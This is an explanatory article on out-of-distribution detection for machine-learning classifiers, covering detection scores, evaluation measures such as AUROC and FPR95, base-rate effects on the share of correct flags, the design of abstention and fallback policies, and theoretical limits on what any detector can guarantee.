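# Out-of-distribution detectors and abstention policies: validating the detector and designing what follows a flag

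## Unfamiliar inputs, detectors and abstention

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's training data. An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input if its score passes a cut-off. The system can then abstain, which means withholding its own answer and leaving the case to a simpler rule or a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and discusses the field alongside others with similar aims, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and the older study of classifiers that may decline to answer.

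### Why a classifier answers anyway

A classifier learns from examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its developers usually assume that the inputs it receives in use will follow the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that the same kinds of input will appear about as often. Yang and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. They give the example of a food classifier that breaks it when users upload selfies, which the classifier labels as dishes because its list contains nothing else.

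The reason lies in the last step of the computation. The network produces one raw score f for each class on its list, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

p(class i) = exp(f_i) / [exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_N)]

The probabilities of the N listed classes always add up to one, so none is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between raw scores. In a classifier of cats and dogs, raw scores of 4 for cat and 1 for dog give "cat" a probability of 95%, and so do raw scores of −6 and −9. An image that barely resembles either animal can therefore receive the same confident label as a clear photograph of a cat. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider an airplane shown to such a classifier. If the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier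 may label it with high confidence, because training did not reward the network for learning how airplanes differ from both.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They call such failures silent because the output gives no sign of a problem. But they also found that unfamiliar inputs tend to get a somewhat lower top probability than familiar ones, even when both look high on their own. They built a first detector on this difference, and many other scores have followed.

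### From score to escalation

Suppose the food classifier, now with a detector attached, receives a selfie. The classifier labels it "pizza" with 93% confidence. The detector scores it 0.8, where higher means less familiar (some detectors reverse the scale). The operator has set the threshold at 0.6, so the detector flags the selfie.

A flag has no effect until someone writes a rule linking it to a consequence. If the rule is to abstain, the system withholds the answer "pizza". What it does immediately instead is the fallback, such as showing a message that the app recognises no dish. The picture may then go to a moderator with the authority to decide what it is, which is called escalation.

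A fallback is easy to provide in a photo app, but it can be the hard part of designing other products. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that many products cannot safely shut down when an unfamiliar input arrives, and that a self-driving car on a highway cannot pause its perception until the images look normal again. When such a system abstains from one action, it has to take another.

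### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if it comes from a different one. The distribution can differ in two ways. Semantic shift introduces new classes, for which the model has no correct label. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both with driving: a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that never learned that category, while night-time is a covariate shift, in which the categories may be familiar but performance can be expected to drop.

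The distinction matters because the two cases call for different responses. No listed answer is right for the bicycle, but the right answer for a night-time image is still on the list, and a good classifier should find it. Yang and colleagues report that most research on detection therefore aims at new classes and leaves changes of appearance to the study of generalisation. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of benchmarks, even counts a blurry dog as in-distribution, since its label is still "dog". In medical imaging, however, Yang and colleagues note that an operator may want predictions only for inputs exactly like the training data. Whether a detector is right to flag every night-time image therefore depends on the policy, which the operator has to specify before anyone can count the detector's errors.

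Unfamiliar inputs also range from near OOD, which closely resemble the training data, to far OOD, which clearly do not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near cases, and handwritten digits or surface textures as far ones. They could not divide the test sets as cleanly by meaning for ImageNet, a much larger image collection with a thousand classes, so they sorted them by how hard they were for detectors. "Near" on that benchmark therefore partly means "hard to detect".

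A classifier can also be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) examines which of a classifier's mistakes would remain with a perfect detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar input and accepts every familiar one. In most of its experiments, which covered 27 unfamiliar datasets, more than 7% of the mistakes remained, because classifiers also err on familiar inputs. Where the shift involved no new classes, the perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. Abstention policies therefore need their own measures, based on the errors that remain among the cases the system decides itself.

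### Two errors and two measures

A detector can err by flagging a familiar input (a false alarm) or by failing to flag an unfamiliar one (a miss). A stricter threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs flagged at every possible threshold.

The area under that curve, the AUROC, condenses it into one number with a simple meaning. Draw one familiar and one unfamiliar input at random. With s as the detector's score, higher for less familiar, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives

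AUROC = Pr[s(unfamiliar) > s(familiar)] + ½ Pr[s(unfamiliar) = s(familiar)]

A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking has 100%. Distance from the training data clearly affects AUROC. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with ImageNet, the ASH method had an AUROC of about 96% on far OOD images and about 78% on near ones.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a detector in use has only one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, reports that for one of its nine kinds of artificial anomaly, the detector with the lower false-positive rate at a fixed operating point had the worse AUROC.

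The usual measure at a single threshold is FPR95, the false positive rate when the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats familiar inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input accepted as familiar. FPR95 is therefore a miss rate, although most people would take a "positive" to be an alarm. *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) define it the same way.

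Other researchers make unfamiliar inputs the positive class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs it then flags by mistake. Zhang and colleagues choose the same positive class. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed, but FPR95 is not, so anyone comparing two published figures has to check which definition each one uses. Below, FPR95 means the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector fails to flag.

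### Ten thousand cases a day

Take an invented image classifier that receives 10,000 cases a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its operator sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar cases, and at that threshold the detector catches 70% of unfamiliar ones, an FPR95 of 30%. On an average day the cases fall out like this:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
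| Unfamiliar | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

Of the 565 flags, 70 are correct, or about 12%. The other 495 are false alarms. (Under the swapped definition, an FPR95 of 30% would describe a very different day, with 5 misses and 2,970 false alarms.)

The invented detector is no worse than some published ones. Liang and colleagues tested the method of Hendrycks and Gimpel on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using cropped photographs from another collection as the unfamiliar inputs. They found an AUROC of 95.3% and an FPR95 of 34.7%, which is slightly higher than the invented detector's miss rate. Harder tests give far worse figures. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites miss rates of 60 to 96% on the OpenOOD benchmark at thresholds of this kind.

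A detector with an AUROC of 95% can still raise mostly false flags when familiar inputs far outnumber unfamiliar ones, because a small error rate on the large group can produce more flags than a high success rate on the small one. AUROC measures how often a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. At an AUROC of 95.3%, the familiar input scores higher in 4.7% of pairs. The day's intake includes 9,900 familiar cases, so on average about 465 of them score higher than a given unfamiliar case.

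In general, if π is the share of unfamiliar inputs in the stream,

share of flags that are correct = π × catch rate / [π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

For the invented classifier this is 0.01 × 0.70 / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.05), which gives the 12% again. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate belong to the detector and its threshold. The share π belongs to the place where someone installs it, and changing π alone changes the result completely:

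| Unfamiliar share of inputs | Correct flags per 10,000 inputs | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3,500 | 250 | 93% |
| 1 in 6 | 1,167 | 417 | 74% |
| 1 in 10 | 700 | 450 | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | about 500 | 1.4% |

AUROC is identical in every row. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) state formally in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that AUROC depends on the familiar and unfamiliar distributions but not on the proportion in which they are mixed. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already warned that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other, and they reported a second measure that does respond to rarity. But such a measure reflects the mixture in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one unfamiliar input to every five familiar ones, which matches the second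 row of the table and is far from the fourth.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect outside image recognition. Their detector scanned the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves and recorded each as an economic announcement. Official calendars later showed which were real. They ran the detector on three sets of candidate dates. When every date had a real announcement, none of the detections were false. When 82% of dates had one, 9% of detections were false, and when about 10% did, 82% of detections were false. Averaging the results from the first two sets would have predicted that 95.5% of detections in the third were correct. The actual share was 18.3%, and the formula above, given the detector's error rates, predicted 17.7%.

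Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when the inputs it is meant to flag are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examines a combination of several detectors for AI-generated images, which has an AUROC of 99.85% on images like those it was built for. If 1% of images in a stream were synthetic, about 13% of its alerts would be correct. For a competing detector with a false-positive rate 9.4 times lower, 57% would be correct.

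That comparison suggests that reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching more unfamiliar cases does. If the invented detector caught all 100 unfamiliar cases and still flagged 5% of familiar ones, the share of correct flags would rise only from 12% to 17%. Cutting false alarms to 1%, with the catch rate still at 70%, would raise it to 41%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a system that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

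The flags are still useful. Unfamiliar cases make up 1% of the day's intake but 12% of the flagged pile, so they are much easier to find there. The accepted pile is 99.7% familiar, compared with 99% for the whole intake, so it is easy to overrate how much the detector improved it. The 30 unfamiliar cases left in that pile have ordinary labels, some probably assigned with high confidence, and nothing marks them out from the 9,405 familiar cases.

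An operator who installs such a detector therefore has to work out what can be known about the 30 misses, even though nobody sees them and future ones may be of a kind no test included. The operator also has to decide what to do with the 565 flagged cases, seven in eight of which the classifier was trained to handle.

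## What detectors measure and where each kind fails

Of the 100 unfamiliar cases each day, the 30 that the invented detector misses are those that look ordinary on whatever quantity it computes, so an operator who knows that quantity can partly predict them. Most detectors compute a score from an existing classifier's outputs or internal features. Li and colleagues argue that no such score measures what users want to know, which is whether the input came from a different distribution. A score from the outputs measures how unsure the classifier is about which listed class to pick, while a score from the features measures how far the input lies from the training data as the network represents it. Either score can be low for an unfamiliar input or high for a familiar one, and the detector errs in those cases.

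### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The cheapest detectors need only the raw scores f that the network produces for its N classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the maximum softmax probability, the highest of the class probabilities. The maximum logit is the highest raw score itself, before softmax ("logit" is the usual name for a raw score). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the raw scores together, the energy:

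E(x) = −log [exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_N)]

A higher energy means a less familiar input. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, raw scores of 4 and 1 gave the same softmax probabilities as scores of −6 and −9. Their maximum logits are 4 and −6, and their energies are −4.05 and 5.95, so either measure separates two such images easily. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

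A short identity explains the difference:

log(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit + E(x)

Familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy than unfamiliar ones. Adding the two values cancels much of this difference, and for the two cat images it cancels all of it (4 − 4.05 and −6 + 5.95 are both −0.05). On a network trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that using energy instead of the softmax score cut the average FPR95 over six unfamiliar collections from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the softmax score had the better AUROC on photographs of surface textures.

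All these scores start from numbers that the network computes to choose between listed classes, so they fail on familiar inputs that are hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one listed class, and a good classifier should be unsure about them. Li and colleagues tested how well output-based scores separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, and found an AUROC of only about 60%.

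The opposite error, missing an unfamiliar input, can occur when the input happens to have the features of one of the classifier's classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. It labelled the dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. A full ImageNet classifier was also confidently wrong about photographs of striped surfaces, and every output-based score they tried did about as well as chance at detecting them.

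Such inputs are common in the standard tests. With ImageNet as the familiar data, Li and colleagues tested 14 models on three unfamiliar datasets. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability and above 60% for the maximum logit, the energy and the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread). They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The detector accepted 83 to 88% of sentence pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia and 95 to 96% of pairs drawn from image captions, a source the model had not trained on. On the captions, the detector was no better than random scores, which would accept 95%.

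*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image network, found that the maximum softmax probability is highly sensitive to whether the classifier's answer is correct. It may therefore be useful for deciding when to abstain, even where it is poor at detecting new classes. The paper also found that detection first improved and then declined as the networks became more accurate, so an operator cannot assume that a more accurate classifier will allow better detection.

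### Distance between features

Before its last layer, a network has turned the image into a list of numbers called features, written h(x). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to measure how far these lie from the features of the training images. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how the features vary around those means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

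M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. With a single feature, a deviation of 2 contributes 1 if the variance is 4 and 16 if the variance is 0.25.

Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and tested it with photographs of scenes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, their detector caught 90.9% of the scenes, compared with 45.6% for the earlier method of Liang and colleagues. Much of the gain may come from refinements. In a breakdown for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the plain distance caught 54.5%, and adding a small adjustment to each image and a weighted combination of distances from several layers raised this to 96.4%. A newer version, Mahalanobis++, rescales every feature vector to length one before measuring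 the distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that this stops the score from depending on the vector's length.

No distance measure helps if the network never learned features that separate the new inputs from its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network may have learned to tell cats from airplanes and trucks by features such as fur and ears, which dogs also have.

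Li and colleagues devised an oracle test to find out how much error a better distance could remove. They took networks trained on ImageNet, collected the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, and trained a linear classifier on those features to tell the two groups apart. They then measured its AUROC on held-out images. No detector in use can be trained this way, because its builder does not have the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error (100% minus its AUROC) irreducible, because the two groups' features overlap and no feature-based score can separate them. That term is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier could separate the groups a little better. The test also covers only the last set of features, while Lee and colleagues often got better scores from earlier layers.

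Ordinary detectors fall well short of the oracle, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to irrelevant features. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, though only a few directions separate any given unfamiliar collection from the familiar data. When they used only the 32 to 256 directions that best separated each collection, the AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and wildlife photographs worse, so an operator would have to know what kind of unfamiliar data to expect before choosing directions.

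Balachandran (2026) has since found the same gap. *Decodable but Not Detectable* compared detectors with a classifier trained on labelled examples of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, in 19 settings across seven datasets. The classifier had an AUROC of 87 to 100%, and no detector closed the gap. In the hardest case, newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the detectors scored 51 to 60% and the classifier scored 88%.

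In other fields the features themselves can be the main obstacle. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict physical properties of materials, using unfamiliar compositions and crystal structures as the out-of-distribution cases. The best detector had an average AUROC of 53.1% over 264 settings. Even classifiers trained with labels for which materials were unfamiliar averaged only 54.3%, and in the median setting they did no better than chance. In a minority of settings they separated the groups almost perfectly, so a better score could help there. Elsewhere, improvement would require training a different network. These networks predict quantities, so their features need not form class clusters, and the figures may not carry over to classification networks. Where the network predicted unfamiliar materials worse than familiar ones, distance scores worked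 better the larger that difference was.

### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

A detector can model the familiar inputs directly instead of relying on a classifier, which learns only what separates its classes. A density model learns a function p(x) that is high where training inputs concentrate, and the detector flags inputs where p(x) is low. Many generative models, which produce new images resembling their training data, also provide such a density.

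*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that flagging low-density inputs fails on a test that looks very easy. Models trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. Newer generative models have the same problem. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) includes a diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators, in its comparison. The model's likelihood had an AUROC of 9.1% on this test, which means that when a house number was paired with a new CIFAR-10 image, the house number got the higher likelihood about nine times in ten.

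Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show that even a perfect density model would do this. Let the familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model know that density exactly. Let the unfamiliar data have mean 0 and a tiny variance ε². The average log density is

−½ log 2π − ½ ≈ −1.42 for familiar data, and
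−½ log 2π − ½ε² ≈ −0.92 for unfamiliar data.

The unfamiliar points lie where the density of the familiar data is highest, so they look more familiar than the familiar points do. Images of house numbers appear to relate to CIFAR-10 in the same way, with roughly the same average image and less variation. With thousands of pixels, we can no longer assume that data are common where density is highest. Samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution lie in a thin shell far from the centre, and almost none fall near the centre itself, where the density peaks.

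Li and colleagues also point out that improving a density model can make it worse at detection. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar data follow normal distributions with variance 1, the familiar data with mean 0 and the unfamiliar data with mean 2. The model is also a normal distribution with variance 1, but its centre is adjustable. A centre of 0 is correct and fits the familiar data best, but the best centre for detection is minus infinity. The table shows a few cases, with an added column for unfamiliar data centred around −2.

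| Centre of the model | Average log density of familiar data | AUROC, unfamiliar data around +2 | AUROC, unfamiliar data around −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | −1.42 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| −1 | −1.92 | 91.9% | 50% |
| −3 | −5.92 | 92.1% | 8% |

The correct model scores points at −2 and +2 as equally strange, although large positive values are more likely to be unfamiliar and large negative ones are almost certainly familiar. Moving the centre to the left corrects this mistake, but it assumes that the unfamiliar data are on the positive side. The last column shows how much worse the detector does when that assumption is wrong.

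By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator. Zhang and Wischik point out that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding this ratio gives the fewest misses for any fixed rate of false alarms. The numerator is unknown, so every detector relies on a guess, stated or not, about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Flagging low density amounts to assuming that they are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Other methods replace the numerator with a second model trained on general images, or with the size of the compressed image file, which corrects for the high density that simple images tend to get.

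In real networks, too, a better fit can come with worse detection. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to a standard network's ImageNet features, as the Mahalanobis score does. They then gradually worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance with a trivial one, and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step.

A popular fix is to flag densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes two such scores. Typicality is the absolute difference between an input's negative log density and the average over familiar validation data. Density of states estimation (DoSE) computes several statistics of each input and adds up how probable each one is among familiar inputs. In the comparison by Barkley and colleagues, the fix works for house numbers against CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of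 87.0% for typicality and 95.5% for DoSE. These fall to 54.8% and 57.1% when the unfamiliar images come from CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's. Li and colleagues add that someone still has to choose the statistic. For example, the centre of a high-dimensional normal distribution is very untypical in its distance from the origin but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates.

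### Ensembles and epistemic uncertainty

A classifier can be unsure because the input is ambiguous, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, or because its training data leave open which of several models is right, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The hope is that epistemic uncertainty grows away from the training data. A common way to estimate it is an ensemble. Developers train the same classifier several times from different random starting points and see how much the copies disagree. With H for entropy, the total splits in two:

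H(average prediction) = average H(single prediction) + disagreement

Suppose one member of a two-model ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 95% and the other gives "dog" 95%. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.71 bits measure their disagreement. If both members had given 50–50, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. An ensemble can therefore distinguish an ambiguous input, such as a blurred photo of a cat, from one that gives its members no common basis for an answer, which a single softmax output cannot do.

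Li and colleagues object that disagreement among plausible models concerns which listed label is right, and that it fades as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data on cats and dogs, only one model remains plausible, and epistemic uncertainty falls to zero for every input, including airplanes, which are still unfamiliar. They tested this argument on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Bayesian method that keeps a range of plausible values for the last layer's parameters. As they added training data, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary single model. The experiment varied only one layer, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect would appear in a full ensemble. But the result gives companies reason to doubt that such a detector will improve as they collect more data.

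### Training with example outliers

Every method so far learns from familiar data alone. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, adds a large collection of other inputs during training. In the form that Li and colleagues tested, the network minimises

loss = (average error on familiar inputs) + α × (average error on outliers, measured against equal probabilities for all N classes)

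so it learns to be sure about familiar inputs and to spread its probabilities evenly over the outliers. The weight α sets the balance. Hendrycks and colleagues found that what the network learns this way carries over to outliers of kinds it has not seen.

Training with outliers greatly improves benchmark results. Liu and colleagues, who used a web collection of tiny images as outliers, report an average FPR95 of 8.5% for CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure. Their own variant, which trains the network to give familiar inputs low energy and outliers high energy, reduced it to 3.3%, compared with 33% for the energy score without outliers. Zhang and Wischik suspect that real images work so well as training outliers because they resemble the test outliers or overlap with their domains. If so, the gains may be smaller in deployment, where unfamiliar inputs may not resemble the training outliers.

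Li and colleagues also found drawbacks to outlier exposure. Their CIFAR-10 network became better at detecting most collections of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look unlike the photographs used as outliers. The network also lost more than 10% of its accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred or noisy images. An operator who wants correct answers on night-time images would therefore get fewer of them after outlier exposure.

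A more direct approach is to give the classifier an extra class for "other". Li and colleagues consider this the most natural way to ask a classifier the right question. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", then tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The method works for an operator who can collect examples of what will arrive, such as the operator of a food app that already receives thousands of selfies, but it offers little protection against the first input of a new kind.

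### Broad pre-training and the detectors of 2026

Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on large and varied data helps, because a network that has learned about many things has features for telling them apart, but they argue that scale is not enough. With the largest model they tested, an image network called DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% when separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. The best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle at every model size.

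Barkley and colleagues give the strongest evidence for optimism. They applied a Mahalanobis distance with a single mean and no class labels to an unmodified DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The largest version they used nearly solved far-OOD detection, with an AUROC of at least 98% in the pairings they tried among CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers and celebrity faces. Even for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC reached 97%. On two harder near-OOD tests with 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, moving from the smallest version to the largest raised the AUROC from about 71% to 86.5% on one test and from about 70% to 90.8% on the other. A far more elaborate detector had almost the same results on the largest version, which suggests that the choice of network now matters more than the choice of score.

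Pre-training on a huge image collection answers part of the criticism. Training only on cats, airplanes and trucks doesn't require a network to represent dogs, but a network pre-trained on such a collection probably does represent them. Its features then separate dogs from cats even though its operator has listed cats but not dogs. Li and colleagues had seen a version of this effect, a sudden jump in detection for models whose pre-training data included the collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from. The benefit is limited to what the pre-training covers, so an operator with industrial X-rays or a new kind of sensor may get much less of it.

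New classes from the same source as the familiar ones remain hard to detect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proposes a training method in which a second network, the teacher, guides the classifier, and tests it on eight single-domain datasets. For inputs from outside the domain, the method lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score from 25.6% to 13.9%, and the teacher alone reached 1.1%. But the teacher missed 81.2% of inputs from held-out classes within the domain, a problem the paper calls largely unsolved.

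Combining signals has helped less. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to a softmax score and saw gains on textures but no clear advantage on other collections. A network computes its outputs from its features, so inputs with the same features also have the same outputs. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines the energy score with two measures of how stable the network's decision is when the input changes slightly. It had a better average AUROC than 15 other detectors on images altered to mislead the classifier, though the alterations did not target the detector itself. On the standard benchmarks, Gursoy and Mansard describe it only as competitive.

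*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that carry one of its thousand labels but show something else, such as a freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray. Human checkers had once let these images through, so they are harder than most of what a deployed system would receive. Across 21 detectors on eight classifiers, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, for a large DINOv3 with a Mahalanobis-type score. Another of the classifiers, with the best detector for each collection, missed 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of NINCO (a set that its makers had checked by hand for familiar objects) and 65% of the mislabelled images. At those rates, the invented classifier would miss about one of its 100 unfamiliar cases a day if they were like the plants, and 65 if they were like the mislabelled images.

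Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images to words, which can be given a version of the "other" class without retraining. The detector compares an image with the thousand listed names and with a list of names for other things, and flags it if too little of the total similarity falls on the listed names. When a language model supplied the other names by suggesting 20 close relatives of each listed class, the average FPR95 over eight models was 58.6%. When the researchers supplied the true names of the 522 things in the test images, the average dropped to 13.8%, and the best model reached 6%. The models could therefore separate most of the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, but only when the names of the unfamiliar things were supplied in advance.

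## Why no detector can guarantee to catch every unfamiliar input

Training data that contain only familiar things do not include the names of unfamiliar ones, so Rozumnyi and colleagues had to supply those names. The same training set could also arise in many different situations, each with different unfamiliar inputs, and a detector built from it will fail in some of them.

### Two worlds with the same training data

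Suppose a developer trains a classifier to recognize a fixed list of mushroom species, using photographs that include no pale specimens, and a user then uploads a picture of a pale mushroom. The picture may show a rare pale form of a listed species, or it may show a species that is not on the list. The detector gives the picture the same score in both cases, because the training photographs are the same. Flagging the picture is a false alarm if the species is listed, and accepting it is a miss if the species is not. No redesign of the detector can rule out both errors, because the training data contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases.

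A single rare form would matter little, since the developer could flag every pale mushroom at the cost of a few false alarms. But training sets leave out a great deal. Suppose that the invented classifier receives a million kinds of image, all equally common, and that its 10,000 training images show about 1% of them. One of the unseen kinds is in fact unfamiliar, and all 100 of the day's unfamiliar cases are of that kind. Suppose also that nothing about an unseen kind hints at whether it is familiar. The detector can safely accept the kinds in its training data, but for the rest it can only flag a larger or smaller share at random:

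| Share of unseen kinds flagged | False alarms per day | Average misses per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 5% | 490 | 95 |
| 70% | 6,861 | 30 |
| 100% | 9,801 | 0 |

The invented detector also misses 30 cases, but with only 495 false alarms. It does so much better because a new photograph of a familiar class usually resembles the training images more than a photograph of a new class does. Assuming this pattern holds is partly a guess about unfamiliar inputs, and Zhang and Wischik argued that every detector relies on such a guess.

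Unlabelled data from deployment do not settle the matter either. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compares a world in which the familiar inputs have drifted harmlessly with one in which unfamiliar inputs have arrived that look exactly like the most unusual familiar ones. The unlabelled stream is identical in both. Say the operator allows false alarms on 5% of familiar cases. If 100 unfamiliar cases have arrived, they are mixed with the most unusual 5% of the 9,900 familiar cases, which makes 595 cases that look alike. If the stream has only drifted, all 10,000 cases are familiar and the detector may flag no more than 500. It has to behave the same way in both worlds, so it can catch at most 500/595, or 84%, of the unfamiliar cases. With a for the permitted false-alarm rate and π for the unfamiliar share, the general limit is

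highest catch rate = a / [π + a(1 − π)]

If half of all cases were unfamiliar, the limit would fall below 10%.

Any detector that reduces an input to a single number also has blind spots. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, as long as different familiar inputs can share a score, some other distributions have exactly the same spread of scores as the familiar data. On these distributions, the detector's catch rate equals its false-alarm rate. For example, suppose the score is the distance from a centre, and the familiar points lie north and south of it. Unfamiliar points to the east and west at the same distances get the same scores. Changing the score moves the blind spot but doesn't remove it. Some blind spots contain ordinary images, such as the striped surfaces on which Li and colleagues found output-based scores no better than chance.

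### What a guarantee would require

Fang and colleagues put the question in the terms of learning theory, first in a conference paper of 2022 and then in the longer version of 2024. A world, which they call a domain, consists of a familiar distribution D_in, an unfamiliar distribution D_out and the share π. The training data come from D_in alone, but the inputs in use come from the mixture

D = (1 − π) D_in + π D_out

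The risk of a detector is its average error on this mixture:

R = (1 − π) R_in + π R_out

In the simplest version, R_in is the false-alarm rate and R_out is the miss rate. The full version also counts wrong labels on familiar inputs. For the invented detector, R is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0525, or 525 errors a day. A system that accepted everything would make only 100 errors a day while missing every unfamiliar input, so a low risk at one value of π is weak evidence that a detector works. Since the training data contain no information about π, Fang and colleagues require a detector to be close to the best for every value of π, which means it has to keep both error rates low.

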